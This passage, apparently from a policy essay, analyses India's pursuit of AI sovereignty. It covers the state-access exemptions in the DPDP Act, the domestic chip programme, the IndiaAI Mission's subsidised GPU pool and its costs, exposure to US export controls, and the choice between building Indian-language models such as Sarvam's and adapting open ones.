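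For AI, a ban on foreign processing would be the most expensive form of data localization. If the government used its new power over significant data fiduciaries, a company could not train a model on the restricted data using computers abroad, however cheap they were, and would have to find enough computing power in India. Prabhu and Mathur, a former cabinet minister and a university head, warn that localization alone would not amount to sovereignty while the foundations of AI remain foreign.

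### The state's access to data

The main political objection is that sovereignty over data may strengthen the Indian state more than its citizens. The Internet Democracy Project's *Data sovereignty of whom* examines how far data sovereignty furthers people's autonomy and choice. Gupta's argument about investigators is open to this objection because he is arguing for easier state access to data.

The DPDP Act restricts the government much less than it restricts a lender. A ministry can use personal data without consent for any function the law gives it, or in the interest of India's sovereignty or security. In one of the Act's examples, a pregnant woman gives her data to a maternity benefits programme, and the government may then use it to check whether she qualifies for other benefits. This probably helps her, but a bank could not reuse her data so freely.

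The 2025 rules also let the government demand information from any data fiduciary or online intermediary, for purposes that include national security and carrying out any function under Indian law. The government can forbid the company to tell the person concerned if disclosure could harm sovereignty or security. Companies must keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year for these purposes. The rules give the example of an e-book seller, which must keep a customer's order details even if she deletes her account.

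The Act exempts the state entirely in certain cases, according to the DPDP Wiki, a compliance guide, so some agencies may not have to follow it at all. Human Rights Watch's *India Data Protection Bill Fosters State Surveillance* (2022) warned that the 2022 draft would enable "unchecked state surveillance", and the Atlantic Council called its government exemptions incredibly broad. Rajmohan argues that localization merely replaces the risk of foreign surveillance with a high likelihood of Indian surveillance, which does nothing for privacy.

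The government calls the law citizen-centred, citing people's rights to see, correct and sometimes erase their data, and a Data Protection Board that it describes as independent. It also says 6,915 comments helped shape the rules. Ministries that are not exempt do have duties under the Act, and when they process data to provide benefits, they must use only what is necessary and keep it secure. But the government appoints the Board's members from names recommended by committees that senior civil servants chair, which is a weak basis for independence when the complaint is against the government.

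The timing also favours the state. The Act revised the exemption for personal information in India's Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request official records. This change took effect in November 2025, eighteen months before most of the new privacy rights. The government insists that officials can still release personal information when the public interest outweighs the harm.

No general law for the India Stack fills these gaps. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) point out in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or the safeguards it must have, even though India has signed cooperation agreements on it with at least 24 countries.

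Gupta contrasts India with China and responds to worries about misuse by presenting DEPA as the safeguard. DEPA may well stop a bank from passing on a borrower's statement, but it doesn't let her refuse a government agency that lawfully demands the same document. Gupta did not discuss the Act's exemptions in the interview, and his examples of misuse all involve companies or foreign states.

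## Domestic chips, GPUs and Indian-language models

Gupta told the Stimson Center that some of India's bigger problems, like data centres and control over data, "are getting solved". He wants the country to focus next on the chips in cars, televisions, phones and security cameras, along with simple memory chips. He thinks rivals to Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many companies use to train AI models, can come later.

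Gupta is optimistic about the data centres. According to w.media's *India lays the roadmap for democratizing access to AI*, India has nearly 20% of the world's data but only 3% of its data-centre capacity. That capacity is expected to grow from about 960 megawatts to 9,200 by 2030, so most of it still has to be built.

### Everyday chips first

Gupta is motivated partly by worry about backdoors in ordinary chips. He also wants to reduce imports and create jobs, and he considers simple chips "an easier substitution than trying to build the next H100".

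Gupta cites mobile phones as a precedent. India used to import almost all its phones, but he says it now makes 95% of its Android phones and last year made $52 billion worth of iPhones. Phone factories mostly assemble parts, though, and Gupta acknowledges that India still imports everyday chips. The phone industry shows that India can build factories and create jobs quickly, but making chips takes far more expensive equipment and rarer skills.

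India's chip programme has started roughly where Gupta suggests. Bhandari (2026) reports in *Build, Not Buy* that Micron's chip assembly and testing plant in Gujarat and Tata's packaging plant in Assam are close to commercial-scale production. Tata is also working with the Taiwanese company PSMC on India's first large commercial chip factory. In June 2026 the government presented 12 semiconductor projects worth 1.64 trillion rupees, according to Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026).

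A $13.4 billion chip fund followed in August. It offers chip designers start-up subsidies of up to 50% and covers 30% of equipment makers' capital spending, according to *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hopes India can become self-sufficient in chips in about six years.

The government wants high-end chips sooner than Gupta does. The IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said in November that India aims to develop its own GPU within two years, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). An Indian company could design such a chip but would probably need a foreign factory to make it. Kiran Gajendra, a network architect, estimates in ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) that a leading-edge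 factory would take ten years and billions of dollars to build.

That makes Gupta's sequence reasonable as industrial policy, but it does little for AI. He calls AI the new battleground, yet his plan leaves AI hardware until last. A country that makes all its own camera chips still needs foreign GPUs to train a large model. His worry about backdoors applies at least as strongly to GPUs, since one GPU in a bank's data centre may process thousands of customers' records. Gupta would accept certification of imported chips, but he does not say who would inspect chips as complex as GPUs.

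Bhandari suggests connecting the two goals through advanced packaging, which speeds up AI work without a newer manufacturing process by placing many small chips and their memory close together. India could make interposers, the layers that connect the chips, using an older 65-nanometre process. Most US export controls apply to other parts of the supply chain, so they would be less of an obstacle. India would also gain bargaining power if foreign GPU makers came to rely on its packaging.

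### The IndiaAI Mission's shared GPUs

For now, India gets its AI computing power from imported chips. The cabinet approved the main public programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024. Gupta did not mention the mission in the interview, and he does not appear to have discussed GPUs or Indian foundation models elsewhere.

The mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.3 billion at the time) over five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). About 45.7 billion of that is for computing power. Private companies buy the GPUs and bid to supply time on them, and the government pays part of the users' bills. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta among the suppliers.

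The lowest bids in the first three rounds averaged about 115 rupees per GPU-hour, meaning one GPU running for one hour. Users pay around 65 rupees, according to Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*. A start-up that rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours:

- At 65 rupees an hour, the start-up pays 46.8 million rupees, or roughly half a million dollars.
- At the average bid of 115 rupees, the supplier receives 82.8 million.
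- The government pays the other 36 million, about 43% of the total.

The best chips cost more. The lowest bid for an H100 was around 140 rupees an hour, so with a 40% subsidy the start-up would pay 84 rupees an hour, or about 60 million rupees for the month. That is still cheaper than Amazon's cloud, where technology columnist Arssh Kumar puts the price of an H100 at $2 to $4 an hour. At that rate, the same month would cost between $1.4 million and $2.9 million.

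Companies building foundation models pay nothing, according to Kumar. However, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that the government is set to take 1 to 2% of Sarvam, the start-up building India's best-known language models, in return for its support. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

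To get access to GPUs, start-ups must be officially recognised and have AI experience, and researchers need a minimum citation record, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). Requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours a month, enough to run about seven GPUs continuously, get automatic approval. A committee reviews larger requests.

#### How many GPUs, and who uses them

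The number of GPUs depends on what is counted. The government reported 38,000 in early 2026, and in February Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India, the government's programme website. At the end of June, Singh still gave the total as more than 38,000. Outlook Respawn cites about 62,000 for the wider programme and a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026.

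These totals can include chips that nobody can use yet. At one point suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

Many of the working GPUs are idle. In March, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that users occupied only a fifth of the GPUs on the mission's portal, and attributed this to slow allocation, slow deployment and customers' lack of money. In July, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects (news agency ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). A pool of 38,000 GPUs running nonstop would use those hours in about ten days. The figure may exclude some foundation-model builders, since Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs alone could use that many hours in about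 three months.

The blog indiaat10 (2026) counted 114 researchers, 47 start-ups and 58 government bodies among the users early in the year. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant Singh interviewed, estimated that training takes up around 80% of the hours. But more than 60% of the start-ups asking for access want GPUs for inference, or running a finished model for customers. About another quarter of demand is for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a company's own data.

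Price is therefore only one obstacle. Kate said that a seven-day limit on leases makes fine-tuning risky, and that start-ups want predictable access more than cheaper chips. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public AI supercomputer. A bank could not depend on such a service for its daily work.

In October, an official told Business Standard that Indian demand was too low and that suppliers would be able to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world. The government also plans to buy five years of time in advance on the next 10,000 GPUs. At the two example prices the official gave, 57 and 168 rupees an hour, this would cost between 25 and 74 billion rupees before any payments from users, a range that includes the mission's whole computing budget.

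#### Comparison with the largest AI companies

The American company xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s for about 200 million GPU-hours, according to Arpan Sow. Grok 3 came out in early 2025, so this is an old benchmark, but that figure is still over 20 times the total GPU-hours Vaishnaw reported to Parliament.

Comparing India's 38,000 GPUs with xAI's 100,000 understates the gap in training capacity. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results over fast connections. India's GPUs are spread across more than a dozen companies, and Subbarao says many are better suited to inference than to training the most advanced models. A fairer comparison is with Sarvam's allocation of 4,096 GPUs, about one twenty-fourth of xAI's total.

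India may not want to close that gap. Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission, said the country was not in the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can (Sharma, 2026, *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim*).

### Cut cables and export controls

GPUs in India can keep AI services running if the data link to the United States is cut, which is Gupta's test. A bank that has downloaded an AI model and runs it on GPUs in Mumbai needs no connection to America. If the bank instead sends its questions to a model in Virginia, it loses its AI services when the link is cut.

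If US export controls stopped GPU sales to India, the chips already in Mumbai would keep running. But the bank could not buy more or replace those that failed, and within a few years its hardware would be well behind its foreign competitors'. A stock of imported GPUs gives India some time before a cutoff takes full effect, and slightly more if some of them are idle.

In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on how many AI chips most countries could import. Bhandari writes that 18 countries were exempt, while others, like India, would have needed government-to-government assurances to get the larger amounts. The Trump administration dropped the framework, but the US Government Accountability Office later found that this decision had to go to Congress before it could formally take effect. China faces tighter terms. Gajendra reports that Nvidia needs a licence for each sale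 there of its best exportable chip, cannot exceed a volume cap, and must give the US government 25% of the revenue.

Buying from several companies would not solve this. American firms supplied all 38,000 GPUs in the mission's pool (Joshi, 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*), and the US government can restrict them all. China also makes AI chips, but Gupta would probably not accept them in critical systems.

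Joshi describes a new supercomputer that India will host but not fully control. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, will pay for it, and the American company Cerebras will supply the chips. Indian rules will cover the data, and India will have legal authority over the machine's use, but it will still need the US government's permission for replacement parts.

An Indian GPU would reduce this dependence only if people used it. Kumar argues that cheap access to Nvidia's chips is the largest obstacle to developing one. Bhandari adds that developers have been reluctant to rewrite their programs for new hardware, although some newer chips can run software written for Nvidia's. The mission therefore helps Indian AI companies today by making Nvidia's chips more attractive, even though India wants to replace them. Once Indian GPUs exist, the government could reduce this effect by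 reserving some of its advance purchases for them.

### Bhashini, Sarvam and BharatGen

Gupta's one example of Indian AI is Bhashini, the government's translation and speech platform, which he calls "our own Indian AI stack". It translates Modi's speeches from Hindi into other Indian languages. Officials have also tried it at live events, where Gupta says "sometimes it has worked, sometimes it has not worked".

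Translation matters because models trained mostly on English tend to do worse in Indian languages. A model learns from examples, and the internet has far more English text than Tamil or Odia. Models also read text in small pieces called tokens, which developers choose by finding common sequences in the training data. A common English word is often a single token, but a word in a script that is rarer in the data may be split into many. The greeting "namaste", for example, has six characters in Hindi's Devanagari script, and computers normally store each as three bytes. A model with no tokens for Hindi could need 18 tokens to read it.

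More tokens make each answer slower and more expensive, and leave less room for long documents. Developers can reduce the problem by adding Indian-language text to the training data and Indian-language tokens to the vocabulary, and the leading foreign models have improved. Speech adds difficulties because Indians often mix languages in one sentence and many dialects have few recordings.

Extra GPUs do not help much if there is too little text. Subbarao told Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you" without enough Indian-language data, and noted that the IndiaAI Mission spends nearly half its budget on computing and only a small part on datasets. The mission's AIKosh platform has about 10,000 datasets, but the count is a poor measure of their quality.

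Sarvam is the most prominent attempt to build something better. According to the National e-Governance Division, NeGD (2025), the government chose it in April 2025 to develop an open model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. In February 2026 Sarvam released two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Gajendra says an Indian team trained them on Indian languages and data, using government-funded computing, and that anyone may use them. He adds that the roughly 4,000 Nvidia chips used to train them relied on American design software, Dutch machines and Taiwanese packaging.

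Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model, which 凤凰网 reported in August would arrive within six months. It would still be smaller than the top American and Chinese models.

The government-funded initiative BharatGen has a 17-billion-parameter model called Param2. Hardeep Puri, a government minister, wrote in *From Panini to the AI stack* in The Sangai Express that BharatGen supports 22 Indian languages. The mission is backing 20 models, 12 large and 8 small.

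Independent results from 2026 that compare these models with the best foreign ones are hard to find, and so are full accounts of the Indian models' training data. A useful test would set the same tasks in a dozen Indian languages, include mixed-language speech, and report the cost of each correct answer. Until someone publishes one, the claim that Indian models serve Indians better is plausible but unproven. Joshi does report that Sarvam's technology helps rural patients get medical advice and book appointments over WhatsApp.

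### Building models or adapting them

Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan argues that India must build its own models. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he compares Indians' heavy use of ChatGPT to the colonial cotton trade, in which India exported cotton and imported cloth: "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." He says foreign companies improve their models with Indian users' questions and then sell the results back. He also thinks AI for India has to be native to Indian languages, since 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language.

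Raghavan sells the alternative, and the comparison has limits. A company's terms determine whether it trains on a user's questions, and many business contracts forbid such training. An Indian bank can also keep its data away from foreign companies by running an open foreign model on its own computers.

The best-known sceptic is Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of Infosys and architect of Aadhaar. webjosh's *With DeepSeek, are India’s foundational AI model dreams closer to reality?* reports him saying that "foundation models are not the best use of your money" and that a country with $50 billion to spend should put it into computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek then weakened his argument by releasing its R1 model, which reportedly cost $6 million. That figure leaves out most of the spending on research, staff and hardware, but it made building such a model look affordable to Indian companies.

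Gajendra says that even if training becomes cheaper, an Indian company would have to compete with the free versions of American chatbots and with open Chinese models, so private investors have little reason to fund it. The government could help by promising to buy Indian AI for its own offices. But India protected its industries for decades after independence, and he says many stopped improving. He therefore wants any support to have a firm end date.

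Adapting an open model is cheaper. According to NVIDIA, the Indian company Gnani adapted an NVIDIA speech model to Indian languages, cut its running costs by a factor of 15, and can now handle over 10 million calls a day. The National Payments Corporation of India, which operates UPI, is considering a similar approach for a financial model trained on its own data.

But adapting open models does not guarantee access to better ones in future, since developers can keep their best for chosen customers. Bhandari notes that none of the about 40 organisations first offered Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 was Indian. A country that has trained its own models also has engineers who can train the next one, and that skill is hard to acquire in an emergency. This seems the best reason for India to build at least some models, even if they are not the most capable.

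Joshi favours what analysts call managed interdependence, in which a country builds its own capacity in some areas and relies on several partners for the rest. Indian companies already build models and adapt existing ones. Gnani is developing a speech model that the government counts as indigenous. In November, Sarvam opened a service that offers its own models and foreign ones on GPUs in India.

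The two approaches compete most directly for GPUs. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, told Singh that the government should concentrate its subsidised chips on a few deserving organisations, because large models benefit from scale. Gupta would rather see 500 successful start-ups than a handful of giants, and most start-ups need GPUs to adapt and run models. The India Stack could serve all of them at once because copying software costs almost nothing, but while a GPU is training Sarvam's next model for a month, no one else can use it.

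Gupta has not said publicly whether India should build its own models or adapt open ones. His demand that critical sectors be self-reliant and his pride in Bhashini both favour building. But he accepts foreign software under Indian control, asks for "good" rather than absolute control, and would put off competing with the H100. On balance, his views fit better with adapting open models and running them in India, at least for now. That approach would also let a bank pass his test years before India could make its own GPUs.
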